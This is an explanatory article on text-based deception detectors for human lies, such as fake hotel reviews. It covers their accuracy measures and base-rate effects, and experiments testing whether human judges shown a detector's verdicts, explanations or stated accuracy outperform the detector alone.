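# Algorithmic Deception Detectors as Aids to Human Judges

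## How people and machines judge deception

Deception detection is the task of telling whether a speaker or writer is deliberately leading others to believe something he or she knows to be false. Police interviewers, fraud investigators and people who read reviews before booking a hotel all attempt it. For more than twenty years, researchers have trained computer programs, called detectors, to do it from text. In some experiments, they show the detector's verdict to a person, called the judge, who makes the final decision. Whether a detector can help depends first on how well it and the judge each do alone.

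A person or a machine might have to judge whether a five-star review of the James Chicago Hotel is genuine or fake. The reviewer says they went there with their husband for their anniversary and knew on arrival that they had "made the right choice". They call the rooms "BEAUTIFUL" and the staff wonderful, with two exclamation marks. They say the area suits someone who loves to shop, and that the couple will "definatly" be back.

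*Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination* (Ott, Choi and colleagues, 2011) prints a fake hotel review beside a genuine review of the same hotel, and there is no obvious difference between them. A worker on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for small payments, wrote the fake one for one dollar. The genuine one praises the service, the modern rooms and the short walk to the sights.

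### People without help

Unaided people detect deception slightly better than chance. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of deception judgments*, pooled 206 documents covering 24,483 judges who had to sort lies from truths in real time, without training or special aids. On average the judges got 54% right. Psychologists usually call this near chance, and the advantage over guessing makes little difference to anyone who has to act on a single verdict. But Timothy Levine, a communication researcher, points out in *Five Reasons Why I Am Skeptical That Indirect or Unconscious Lie Detection Is Superior to Direct Deception Detection* that this advantage is far too consistent across nearly 300 tests to be luck.

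The 54% average combines 61% accuracy on truths with only 47% on lies. The main reason for the gap is truth bias, the tendency to judge more statements truthful than actually are. *Increasing skepticism toward potential liars* reports that about 57% of all judgments in the same meta-analysis were "truthful", so the accusation rate (the share of all statements that judges call lies) was about 43%. A judge who believed everybody would get every truth right and every lie wrong. A weaker bias also raises accuracy on truths and lowers it on lies, whatever the judge's skill.

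How much truth bias reduces accuracy depends on how common lies are. Experimenters nearly always show equal numbers of lies and truths. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025), a reanalysis of Bond and DePaulo's data, deals in part with the consequences of this practice. Lies are rarer than that in most of life. If only 5% of statements were lies, judges who still classified 61% of truths and 47% of lies correctly would be right about 60% of the time, because most of the statements they judged would be true.

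Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why do lie-catchers fail?*, tested two explanations for why people detect lies so poorly. The first is that judges may look for the wrong signs. For example, they strongly associate deception with an impression of incompetence (a correlation of 0.59). The second is that lies may carry few signs to look for. This would limit detectors too, because a program can learn better signs than people use only if lies carry them.

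### Counting the errors

A single accuracy figure conceals most of what a judge would want to know about a detector. Suppose a detector attaches a predicted label, "deceptive" or "truthful", to each of 100 statements, half of which are lies:

| Predicted label | Lies | Truths | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Deceptive" | 40 | 15 | 55 |
| "Truthful" | 10 | 35 | 45 |
| All | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Accuracy is the share of labels that are correct, 40 plus 35 out of 100, or 75%. The hit rate is the share of lies that the detector labels deceptive, 40 out of 50, or 80%. The false-alarm rate is the share of truths that it labels deceptive, 15 out of 50, or 30%. Precision is the share of "deceptive" labels that are correct, 40 out of 55, or about 73%. An honest writer will care most about the false-alarm rate, which is the chance of being wrongly accused. A judge who sees a "deceptive" label needs to know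 the precision.

Precision is also the figure that travels worst. It depends on the lie base rate, the share of all statements that are in fact deceptive. Write *h* for the hit rate, *f* for the false-alarm rate and *b* for the lie base rate. Correct accusations then make up *h* × *b* of all statements and false ones make up *f* × (1 − *b*), so

precision = (*h* × *b*) / (*h* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*)).

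When half the statements are deceptive, precision is 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.15), the 73% in the table. If only 5% are lies, the same detector catches 40 of the 50 lies in 1,000 statements but also flags 285 of the 950 truths. Its precision falls to 40 out of 325, or about 12%, so about seven of every eight statements it flags are true. For half of its flags to be correct at that base rate, the detector would need a false-alarm rate of about 4% instead of 30%.

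Accuracy is also a misleading measure here. The detector is correct on about 70% of those 1,000 statements, while a judge who believed all of them would be correct on 95% but catch no lies.

Many detectors produce a score rather than a label, and someone must choose the cut-off above which a statement counts as deceptive. Lowering the cut-off raises both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. AUC ("area under the curve") evaluates the scores without fixing a cut-off. It is the chance that a randomly drawn lie gets a higher deception score than a randomly drawn truth. The 50 lies and 50 truths above form 2,500 possible pairs; if the lie has the higher score in 2,000 of them, the AUC is 0.8. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. Because every pair contains one lie and one truth, AUC does not depend on the base rate of lies. This makes it convenient for comparing detectors, but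 a judge cannot tell from AUC alone how far to trust an accusation.

### How a text classifier is built

A detector of this kind is built from examples already known to be genuine or fake. Ott and colleagues chose the 20 Chicago hotels with the most reviews on the travel site TripAdvisor. They asked Mechanical Turk workers to imagine that they worked in a hotel's marketing department and that their boss wanted a realistic, positive review in a customer's voice. This produced 400 fakes, each by a different worker. The researchers then took all 6,977 TripAdvisor reviews of the same hotels, kept the five-star ones, removed those by first-time reviewers, who seemed more likely to write fakes, and drew 400 with lengths similar to those of the fakes. A follow-up in 2013 added negative reviews, which brought the corpus to 800 genuine and 800 commissioned reviews.

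The next step is to turn each review into a list of numbers. The simplest way is to count how often each word and each pair of neighbouring words appears. Ott and colleagues also used a dictionary program that sorts about 4,500 keywords into 80 categories, such as positive emotion or references to money, and counts how often words from each category appear.

Training then gives each of these features a weight. The linear classifier that did best on the hotel reviews, a support vector machine, multiplies each count by its weight, adds the results and a constant, and classifies the review by whether the total is above or below zero. Training finds the weights that separate the genuine examples from the fake ones by as wide a margin as possible. Words such as "bathroom", "small", "floor" and "location" ended up counting towards genuine, and "luxury", "vacation", "Chicago" and "my husband" towards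 fake. The anniversary review names Chicago three times, mentions the husband in its first words and does not describe the room.

The last step is to test the program on reviews that were not used in training, because a program with thousands of adjustable weights can fit almost any set of examples it was trained on. Ott and colleagues trained on reviews of 16 hotels, tested on reviews of the other four, and repeated this until every hotel had been used for testing. Their best detector classified 89.8% of the reviews correctly. A detector that used only counts of single words got nearly as many right, at 88.4%, while one that used only the dictionary categories got 76.8%.

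Three student volunteers judged 160 of the same reviews and got 62%, 57% and 53% right. Only the first did clearly better than guessing. All three showed truth bias, and one called fewer than 12% of the reviews deceptive. Ott and colleagues then tested a rule that labeled a review deceptive if any one of the students had judged it so. The rule would have caught 61% of the fakes, while the students individually caught between 19% and 36%. It would have removed the truth bias, but it would also have mislabeled 40% of the genuine reviews, leaving accuracy at 61%, no better than the best student's.

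Because the detector and people differed so much in accuracy, the corpus was an obvious choice for later experiments that showed judges a detector's prediction beside the review.

Newer detectors often replace word counts with a language model, a program already trained on enormous amounts of text to predict words. Researchers can fine-tune the model by training it further on statements labelled as lies or truths, much as they would train the older classifiers. They can also prompt it without any special training by describing the task, pasting in the statement and asking for a verdict.

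### Lying, or never having been there?

The figure of nearly 90% for the hotel corpus may partly reflect differences between the reviews other than honesty. The genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor, written by guests who had stayed at the hotels. The fakes came from Mechanical Turk workers, who had a hotel's name and website to go on. A classifier trained to separate the two sets can use any of these differences. The word "bathroom", for example, seems more likely to reflect having seen the bathroom than being honest.

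Soldner, Kleinberg and Johnson (2021), in *Confounds and Overestimations in Fake Review Detection*, measured how much such differences matter, using smartphones. They asked phone owners to write either an honest review or one that reversed their real opinion. Other participants wrote fake reviews of phones they had never owned. The researchers then collected Amazon reviews from verified buyers, matched as far as possible by phone and star rating, and trained the same type of classifier on different combinations:

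| How the fake reviews differed from the genuine ones | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Lying only | 60–70% |
| Lying, and never having owned the phone | 66–74% |
| Lying, and coming from a different website | 84–87% |
| All of these | about 88% |

The lower figure in the first row is for positive reviews, the kind in Ott's original corpus. Soldner and colleagues also compared honest reviews by their own participants with Amazon reviews they presumed honest. The classifier separated these about as well as it separated lies from truths when the two came from different websites, so it was mostly detecting the website. Some of the Amazon reviews may have been fake despite the purchase check, which makes the exact size of the effect uncertain.

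These percentages are for smartphone reviews and Ott's are for hotel reviews, so they can't be compared directly. Part of the difference may even be useful in practice, because people who write real fake reviews usually haven't stayed at the hotel either, and a review site would benefit from detecting that. Traces of the source website would not help a working review site, where fake and genuine reviews are submitted through the same form.

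### Detectors in 2025 and 2026

*A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest estimate of how accurate detectors now are. It reviews 25 years of work on detecting human lies from text and pools the results of 3,653 classifiers. Their average accuracy was 74.4%, adjusted to an even mix of lies and truths. Trained people who score statements by hand against a checklist reach about 70%, and Loconte and colleagues suspect that accuracy has a ceiling between 70% and 75%.

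Newer technology has changed this figure little. Fine-tuned language models did 3.5 percentage points better than simple statistical classifiers, and large language models, which researchers mostly used with prompting alone, did 1.2 points worse. The 74.4% may also be too high, because about a quarter of the reports used Ott's hotel reviews, with the weakness described above, and only one in eight used statements whose truth could be checked. When 90% of the statements belonged to one class, classifiers averaged 83.6% accuracy, below the 90% they would have scored by always naming the larger class.

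Deception classifiers can perform much worse on new topics. Some of the studies that Loconte and colleagues cite found that performance fell to chance when the subject changed, as when a classifier trained on lies about opinions had to judge lies about intentions. Loconte and colleagues report an average drop of up to 4.7 points when classifiers are tested on a separate dataset, but that average covers all kinds of separate dataset, not only those on new topics.

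Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025), in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, give reason to expect worse. They had people argue in writing for a given claim and report whether they believed it. An argument counted as deceptive if it went against the writer's own belief, whether or not the claim was true, so checking facts could not help a detector. Classifiers that did well on an older collection of opinions fell to about chance on these texts, in both German and English. Prompted language models mostly answered "truthful", and the larger ones, GPT-4o and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, were not meaningfully better. These results fit a strong form of Hartwig and Bond's second explanation, that the text of some lies may hold no usable signs. One objection is that people who argue a set position on request have little at stake and may not write like people who need to be believed.

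In *Domain-independent deception*, however, a single language model trained on five deception datasets did well on three of them and came close to the specialised models on the other two. The study also found some verbal cues that very different kinds of deception share. The model's results are encouraging for cases where examples of every kind of lie can be collected in advance, but they don't show how it would perform on a kind it wasn't trained on.

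Most people who want a machine's opinion on a statement will ask a chatbot rather than train a classifier. *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments* (Markowitz and Levine, 2025) reports 12 studies in which Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, playing various characters, judged recordings of people. According to *Can AI tell when someone's lying?*, a Michigan State University account by Higley (2025), the model in one of these studies was right about 85.8% of the lies and 19.5% of the truths. Its false-alarm rate was therefore 80.5%, and its accuracy on an even mix of lies and truths would be 53%. If 5% of the statements were lies, the formula above gives a precision of barely more than 5%, so a judge would learn almost nothing from this detector's accusations.

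The model's bias also changed direction with the setting. When people talked about their feelings towards friends, the model called 71.7% of the statements true and reached its best accuracy, 57.7%. In interrogations about cheating, it judged that more than three-quarters of the interviewees had cheated and were lying about it. On one set of interviews, where human judges score above 70%, the model's accuracy fell to 15.9% when the share of liars was realistic. Because its direction changes, this bias would be hard for a judge to correct for, unlike a consistent one.

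Gemini 1.5 Flash was a small, fast model from 2024, and newer models behave somewhat differently. Barkett, Long and Thakur (2025), in *Reasoning Isn't Enough*, collected 4,800 verdicts from eight models and found less truth bias in reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) cites average truth-bias rates of 59.3% for reasoning models and 71.0% for others, though the gap varies by model. Rates for early language models ranged from 67% to 99%. Less truth bias is welcome, but it does not necessarily make a judge better at detecting deception, as Ott's students showed.

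Language models can now write fake reviews. In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025) mixed 25 real Amazon reviews with 25 written by OpenAI's o1 model, which contained typing errors. The task was to judge whether a machine had written each review, a narrower question than whether the writer was lying. The 288 British participants flagged 36% of the fakes and 34% of the real reviews as fake, so they were in effect guessing. Seven leading language models got between 36% and 50% right, mostly answered "real", and reported an average confidence of about 86 out of 100. One of them, o1, identified almost none of its own reviews as fake.

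The models behind these figures date from mid-2025 or earlier, and general language models have become much more capable since. A stronger model may well detect a contradiction or an implausible detail that an older one missed. But if the writer has argued well for something they do not believe, the text may contain no sign of deception.

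## When a person and a detector together do better than either alone

People classify about 54% of statements correctly and detectors about 74%, so a judge who has a detector's output will probably do better than one without it. It is harder for the pair to do better than the detector alone. Researchers use the term complementarity for cases where team accuracy, the share of final decisions that judges get right when they have the detector's output, is higher than the accuracy of either the judge or the detector alone.

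Suppose a judge alone gets 54% right, a detector alone gets 74%, and the two together get 65%. The judge has gained 11 points, but the team is nine points less accurate than the detector alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, call the judge's gain "augmentation" and use "synergy" for a team that does better than either alone. They accept augmentation as a useful measure where legal, ethical or safety reasons rule out full automation, and accusing someone of lying may well be such a case. In other cases, they argue, people would use either the judge or the detector, whichever is better.

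### What complementarity requires

When only two verdicts are possible, a judge who overrides the detector's label either corrects an error or spoils a correct label. A judge who accepts the label changes nothing. So

team accuracy = detector accuracy + share of statements corrected − share of statements spoiled.

The team beats the detector only if more than half of the judge's overrides are right. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove that this is also enough for the team to do better than either alone if the detector is more accurate than the judge and the judge never rejects a verdict that both reached independently.

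A judge can improve on a detector only by overriding it on statements where it is wrong more often than right. This is difficult because if the detector is right about 74% of statements, a judge who overrides it at random will be wrong 74% of the time. The judge needs some knowledge that the detector lacks and a sense of when to use it.

*How human judgment impairs automated deception detection performance* (Kleinberg and Verschuere, 2020) gives an example of such knowledge. Someone who claims to be flying to London writes that they will take the tube from Stansted Airport, which the tube does not serve. A reader who knows London may become suspicious at once, but a program that counts words cannot notice the mistake. A current language model could probably catch it too, so a judge working with one would need knowledge that is harder to obtain, such as what the same person said last week.

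In medicine, a clinician and an AI together often do no better than the better of the two alone. Campagner and colleagues analysed seven datasets in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's diagnosis and then made a final decision. In only three were the final decisions more accurate than both the clinicians' first diagnoses and the AI's. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, and they overrode it more often when it was right than when it was wrong. Radiologists reading knee scans, for example, kept a correct diagnosis against a mistaken AI 202 times, but kept a mistaken one against a correct AI 238 times. The AI was right in 80% of cases, the radiologists alone in 76% and the two together in 77%. Endoscopists diagnosing colorectal lesions, by contrast, were more accurate than their AI, at 77% against 73%, and reached 80% with its help.

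### An experiment on people's plans

Kleinberg and Verschuere tested whether judges could improve on a deception detector. They asked people online to describe their most significant non-work activity in the coming week, such as a brother's wedding. Some described their real plans. The others were each given a truthful participant's activity that they had not planned themselves, and had to pretend it was theirs. The researchers kept 1,640 statements after removing unusable answers, most of which were too short. Liars and truth-tellers came from the same website and wrote about the same kinds of activity, which avoids one weakness of the hotel reviews. But the liars were describing other people's plans, so they also knew less about the activities than the truth-tellers did.

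The detector was a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many simple decision trees. It used 93 word categories from the kind of dictionary program that Ott and colleagues had applied to hotel reviews. Kleinberg and Verschuere trained it on 80% of the statements and had it score the rest from 0 (certainly truthful) to 100 (certainly deceptive).

They then recruited 586 judges to rate 325 of the remaining statements. Each judge rated five, using a slider with the same scale, and earned an extra 25 pence for every correct judgment. One group worked without the detector, and their slider started at 50. For a second group, the slider started at the detector's score, and the judges could move it anywhere. The third group also started at the detector's score but could move the slider by at most 10 points in either direction. About three judges in each group rated each statement,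 and the researchers averaged their ratings.

| Who decided | Accuracy | Hit rate | Truths judged correctly | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 69% | 76% | 60% | 0.75 |
| Judges alone | 50% | 24% | 78% | 0.52 |
| Judges free to overrule the detector | 51% | 25% | 76% | 0.49 |
| Judges limited to 10 points | 67% | 60% | 74% | 0.74 |

Neither combination beat the detector alone. Judges who could overrule it missed three-quarters of the lies, while the detector alone missed about a quarter. The journal version, *How humans impair automated deception detection performance* (2021), reports the same number of statements, the same 69% accuracy for the detector and the same fall to chance when judges could overrule it. The more detailed figures here come from the 2020 preprint. The preprint's separate counts of agreement imply 49% accuracy for the second group instead of 51%, but both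 are at chance level.

### Did the judges make the detector worse?

Kleinberg and Verschuere conclude that people "actively deteriorate" the detector's performance, probably because of truth bias. Their conclusion suggests that judges considered the detector's score and then adjusted it badly. The figures fit the simpler explanation that judges ignored the score at least as well.

Judges who never saw the detector's score reached the same verdict as the detector on 47.1% of statements, compared with 46.8% for judges who saw the score and could overrule it. The two groups' hit rates and accuracy on truths were also nearly the same. The AUC of 0.49, which is about chance, is perhaps the strongest evidence that judges didn't use the score. If they had started from it and adjusted it clumsily, some of the detector's ability to rank lies above truths should have survived.

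In Kleinberg and Verschuere's study, judges with full control moved deceptive statements towards "truthful" by 21 points on average and truthful statements by 11. Judges who started from 50 showed no such gap. The researchers read this as truth bias acting mainly on lies, but a gap would also appear if judges ignored the detector's score and put the slider where they would have put it anyway. The detector was better than chance, so it gave lies higher scores on average, and these judges would have had to move the slider further for lies.

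The overrides were no better than random ones. Judges in this group reversed the detector on 165 statements and were right on 51 of them, or 31%. The detector was wrong on 31% of all statements, so reversing it on 165 statements picked at random would have worked about as well.

These are group averages, and some judges may have followed the score while others moved against it. The design may also have encouraged judges to disregard the score. The instructions gave no accuracy figure for the detector and told judges to adjust its judgment, and the practice trials had them move the slider. A judge who left the slider alone might have felt they weren't doing the task. But telling judges more does not seem to be enough. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, gave accuracy and confidence figures, and human input still either worsened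 the AI's performance or made no difference.

The better result in the third group owes a lot to the limit. If the detector scored a statement at 75, a judge could bring it down only to 65, which still counts as deceptive. About 145 of the 325 scores were more than 10 points from the midpoint, so judges had practically no way to reverse those verdicts. They make up just over half of the 270 statements on which this group agreed with the detector. On the other 180 or so, judges reversed the detector 51 times, correcting 23 errors and spoiling 28 correct verdicts. (The preprint prints the percentages for these two counts the wrong way round, but the counts fit the reported accuracy of 67%.)

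The limited judges did change the balance of errors. The false-alarm rate fell from 40% to 26% and the hit rate from 76% to 60%, while the AUC barely moved. Raising the detector's cut-off would have had much the same effect without taking up judges' time.

### How much room was there to improve?

One way to look for potential complementarity is to ask what would happen if someone always knew whether to believe the person or the detector. Kleinberg and Verschuere's counts for the judges who worked alone make this easy to calculate:

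| | Judges right | Judges wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Detector right | 107 | 116 |
| Detector wrong | 55 | 45 |

A perfect chooser between the human's and the detector's judgments would be wrong only on the 45 statements that both got wrong. It would be right on 278 of 323, or 86%, which looks like a possible gain of 17 points over the detector's 69%.

This result means little, because a coin would do almost as well as the judges. The coin would be right on about half of the detector's 100 errors, so a perfect chooser between the detector and the coin would be right on 223 + 50 = 273 statements, or about 84.5%. The judges were right on only five more of those 100 statements than a coin would be on average, and a difference that size often arises by chance.

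Truth bias could also account for the five. Given the detector's error rates, roughly 60 of its 100 errors were true statements that it labelled deceptive. A rule of believing every statement would get all of these right. A perfect chooser between that rule and the detector would be right about 88% of the time, more often than one choosing between the judges and the detector, even though the rule requires no skill.

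Nearly all of the apparent potential therefore comes from the imaginary chooser, who already knows which statements are lies. A real judge or program has to choose on some evidence, and the partners' overall accuracy is not enough. Campagner and colleagues cite a mathematical result that a rule for combining verdicts generally can't produce complementarity if it uses only the two accuracies. In this experiment, the best way to settle a disagreement was to follow the detector, which was right in 116 of the 171 cases.

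### Other experiments, on lies and more widely

A 2019 experiment on hotel reviews, which Kleinberg and Verschuere discuss, gave a slightly better result. Judges saw each review with the verdicts of two classifiers and a set of word-category scores. The majority vote of three judges was right on 95.1% of the 3,000 reviews, compared with 94.9% for the better classifier. Only 10% of the reviews were fake, so calling every review genuine would have been right 90% of the time.

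When the judges in that experiment rejected the verdict of both classifiers, they were right on 55 reviews and wrong on 17, a net gain of 38. But they lost 35 of that gain when the classifiers disagreed, because they sided with the less accurate one 64% of the time. So people can correct errors that both classifiers make and still lose most of the benefit by trusting the wrong classifier. The reviews may also have been unusually easy to classify. Three people wrote all 300 fakes, and the genuine reviews came from Booking.com, so judges and classifiers may have picked up on the writers' styles or on the source.

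Results from other fields are similar. Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, on tasks from medical diagnosis to writing. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations (a measure of how spread out scores are) better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. When the AI was better, combining the two did 0.54 worse than the AI alone, and when the person was better, it did 0.46 better than the person alone.

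Detecting lies from text has two features that were associated with losses in this analysis: the task is to choose between fixed options, and the machine is usually better than the person. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust their own judgment. Another, simpler reason may be that the person made the final decision in more than 95% of these systems. A strong judge can benefit from accepting advice occasionally, when unsure, but a weak judge working with a strong detector has to give up their own opinion nearly every time the two disagree, which is hard for someone whose job is to decide.

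Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for several tasks. On fake hotel reviews, the AI was 73% accurate, people alone 55%, and the two together 69%. On bird photographs, the AI was again 73% accurate, but people alone were 81% accurate and the two together 90%.

For the review task, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, used Ott's reviews but no working detector. They fixed the labels in advance so that 22 of the 30 each judge saw were correct, and told judges that the AI was 90% accurate. One group also saw a warning beside ten of the reviews, which were either very short or had many exclamation marks. The warning gave the AI's accuracy on that type of review, which was 40% or 20%. Only this group did significantly better than people working alone, and the 69% appears to be its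 result.

A judge who reversed the label whenever a warning appeared would have got 26 of the 30 right, or 87%, without reading any reviews. The judges did no better than the other groups on the reviews with warnings, and gained mainly by following the AI more often on the rest. But on the bird photographs, people who had a warning about two kinds of woodpecker did better than those who saw only the AI's answer, and people without the AI could also tell the two apart. A warning seems to help most when judges can also use their own knowledge. However, with about 25 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed smaller effects.

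The AI systems in these experiments are now old, and there were early signs that the losses might be shrinking. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the meta-analysis found no overall loss or gain in the studies from 2022 and 2023 taken alone. An October 2026 update, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), suggests that the losses have persisted. It used AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI, and gathered 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. Where researchers had also tested the AI by itself, the team did worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.35 standard deviations. That second figure is based on only 171 comparisons, and falls to 0.20 without the outlying experiments. The human checks on the agents' work were also small. Still, almost all of the studies were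 new, and their results point in the same direction as the earlier ones.

### Dividing the cases

The judge and the detector don't have to work on every statement together. Some online platforms let software settle the clear cases and send only the uncertain ones to human moderators. Compared with using the detector for everything, the change in accuracy is

share of cases handed over × (people's accuracy on them − detector's accuracy on them).

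Kleinberg and Verschuere checked whether this would work for their statements. They looked at the ones with scores near the midpoint, where the detector was least certain:

| Distance from the midpoint | Statements | Detector | Judges alone | Free to overrule | Limited to 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 points | 27 | 50% | 52% | 60% | 50% |
| Up to 5 points | 101 | 56% | 47% | 49% | 53% |
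| Up to 10 points | 180 | 62% | 53% | 55% | 59% |

The 60% in the top row is based on 27 statements and is consistent with a true accuracy anywhere from 39% to 79%. Apart from that figure, the judges were near chance on both the uncertain cases and the clear ones. If the detector had decided the clear cases and judges working alone had decided the 180 uncertain ones, overall accuracy would have been about 64%, five points lower than with the detector alone.

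The detector was right on about 77% of the clear cases and 62% of the uncertain ones, so its scores were a useful guide to where it was likely to fail. But nobody did better than the detector on the uncertain cases. This problem is easy to overlook when planning such a system, because a detector's uncertainty about a case doesn't indicate whether a person will do better.

A more careful rule would hand a case to the person only when the detector's expected accuracy on it is lower than the person's. If the person is right 54% of the time and the detector's scores can be read as probabilities, the rule would hand over only cases with scores between 46 and 54. Fewer than a third of the 325 statements had such scores, and accuracy on those would rise by about two percentage points on average. Overall accuracy would rise by well under one point, which would hardly justify employing the judges.

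If trained people with a checklist kept their usual accuracy of about 70% on the 180 uncertain statements, dividing the cases between them and the detector would raise overall accuracy from 69% to about 73%. Their accuracy might be lower, though, because statements that are hard for a detector may be hard for trained people too. Dividing the cases seems most useful when the person can do more than read the same text, for instance by phoning the wedding venue, asking a follow-up question or looking up a booking. Such checks take too long to do for everyone, but a detector could help decide whose statements to check.

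Dividing cases between a person and a detector also depends on how well the detector's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, which can vary between detectors of equal accuracy. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared AIs that were all 66% accurate but differed in this separation, measured as an AUC. The higher the AUC, the more often people working with the AI outperformed both the AI alone and themselves alone. With each 0.1 increase in AUC, the team's accuracy relative to the better partner was about two percentage points higher. People saw every case in that experiment, so it only indirectly supports dividing cases by confidence.

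Another option is to divide the task between the person and the AI. Only three of the more than 100 experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis assigned them separate parts of the work in advance. The average result was positive, but too uncertain to distinguish from zero. In the 2026 update, experiments that divided the work had better results, whether the pair was compared with the person alone or with the better of the two partners. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that these experiments may differ from the rest in other ways, so controlled tests are still needed to show whether dividing the work caused the better results.

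One promising way to divide the work is to have people rate features of a statement and let a program decide whether it is deceptive. In *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks* (2025), people who judged directly whether statements were true performed at chance, even on unaltered statements. The researchers therefore asked participants in the next study to rate how detailed each statement was. Truthful accounts tend to contain more detail, and according to research summarised by Loconte and colleagues, people who rely on cues of this kind can reach about 70% accuracy. A program could combine such ratings with its own measurements and set the cut-off, so that people's truth bias would not directly affect the verdict. It is not yet known whether this would beat a good detector working alone.

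## What labels, explanations and accuracy figures do for people spotting fake reviews

A detector can help a judge by showing its verdict on a review, its reasons for the verdict, and its accuracy rate. Most of the experiments described so far gave judges a verdict or score, sometimes with something extra, so it is hard to tell what each kind of help contributed. Lai and Tan (2019), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, tested each kind separately and in several combinations, using the hotel reviews of Ott and colleagues.

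Their detector was a linear support vector machine that used only counts of single words. They trained it on 80% of the 1,600 reviews, and it classified 87% of the remaining 320 correctly. Nine groups of 80 Mechanical Turk workers then judged those 320 reviews. Each worker judged 20, so each review received five judgments per group. Before starting, the workers practised on three reviews and saw the correct answers. They earned five cents per review and two cents more for each correct judgment.

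Lai and Tan showed the detector's reasons by highlighting the ten words with the largest weights in each review. One group saw all the highlights in the same shade, and another saw darker shades for larger weights. All highlights were blue, whether the word counted towards genuine or fake, because separate colours might have revealed the detector's verdict. A third group instead saw two similar reviews from the training set, one genuine and one fake. A sentence beside the label gave the detector's accuracy as about 87%.

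| What the judge saw besides the review | Accuracy | Agreement with the label |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% | – |
| Two similar reviews | 54.4% | – |
| Highlighted words, one colour | 55.9% | – |
| Highlighted words, shaded by weight | 57.6% | – |
| Label | 61.9% | 64.4% |
| Label and randomly highlighted words | 69.3% | 73.4% |
| Label and two similar reviews | 69.7% | 74.8% |
| Label and words shaded by weight | 72.5% | 78.7% |
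| Label and stated accuracy | 74.6% | 79.6% |
| (Detector alone) | 87.0% | – |

Explanations shown without a predicted label raised people's accuracy by at most 6.5 percentage points, and this gain may have depended on the practice reviews. One of these reviews was a fake with many highlighted uses of "my", and a worker reported then looking for reviews with the most "my's" and "I's". Lai and Tan suspect that the highlighting might not have helped at all without such a hint.

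Showing judges the label alone raised their accuracy by 10.8 points, less than a third of the gap between unaided judges and the detector. Also telling them the detector's accuracy added another 12.7 points, while shading words instead added 10.6. No group got both. The judges who saw the accuracy figure were also the fastest, averaging 8.3 minutes, compared with 14.4 minutes for those given similar reviews to read. Their speed would make sense if many of them were mostly copying the label.

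### Following the detector or spotting its mistakes

Judges can become more accurate by following a good detector more often, or by getting better at telling when it is wrong. A simple calculation separates the two. Judges who saw the label and the stated accuracy agreed with the label on 79.6% of reviews. Suppose someone had followed the label equally often but had picked those reviews at random. They would have been right whenever they followed a correct label or rejected a wrong one:

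0.796 × 0.87 + 0.204 × 0.13 = 0.719.

This random follower would score 71.9%, and the real judges scored 74.6%. Their discernment, meaning their choice of which labels to follow, therefore added only 2.7 percentage points. Someone with perfect discernment who rejected as many labels would have rejected every incorrect label and scored 92.6%.

The same calculation works for the other groups that saw a label:

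| Shown with the label | Correct labels followed | Wrong labels followed | Judges' accuracy | Random follower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 65.1% | 60.0% | 61.9% | 60.7% |
| Random highlighting | 74.5% | 65.9% | 69.3% | 67.3% |
| Similar reviews | 75.5% | 69.8% | 69.7% | 68.4% |
| Shaded words | 79.4% | 74.1% | 72.5% | 71.2% |
| Stated accuracy | 81.1% | 69.8% | 74.6% | 71.9% |

Discernment accounted for between one and three points in every group. Judges in all groups followed correct labels more often than wrong ones, but the difference was statistically significant only for those who saw the stated accuracy and, oddly, those who saw random highlighting. The detector mislabeled only about 42 of the 320 reviews, giving roughly 208 judgments of wrong labels per group, so small differences between groups mean little. Still, there is no sign that seeing the detector's real reasons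 helped people notice its mistakes. Judges who saw those reasons accepted 74.1% of the wrong labels, more than any other group.

Judges who saw the stated accuracy could have improved without better discernment. They rejected a correct label on about 16% of all reviews and a wrong one on about 4%, so accepting every label would have raised their accuracy by 12 percentage points. The agreement figures also make judges look more deferential than they were, because someone who ignores the label and guesses will still agree with it about half the time. Assuming judges were otherwise as accurate as the unaided group, the label decided the answer on fewer than three reviews in ten for those who saw only the label, and on nearly six in ten for those who also saw its stated accuracy.

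Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, reanalysed these judgments and similarly concluded that judges were poor at telling correct advice from incorrect, and that they also took too little of it. They propose that the judge and the detector each decide without seeing the other's answer. If the two disagree, a second judge who has not seen the label breaks the tie. This method did better than plain advice in all ten datasets they examined, which ranged from skin cancer to deepfakes. However, it did worse than the advice in three of the versions of Lai and Tan's experiment that gave the judge an explanation or an accuracy figure.

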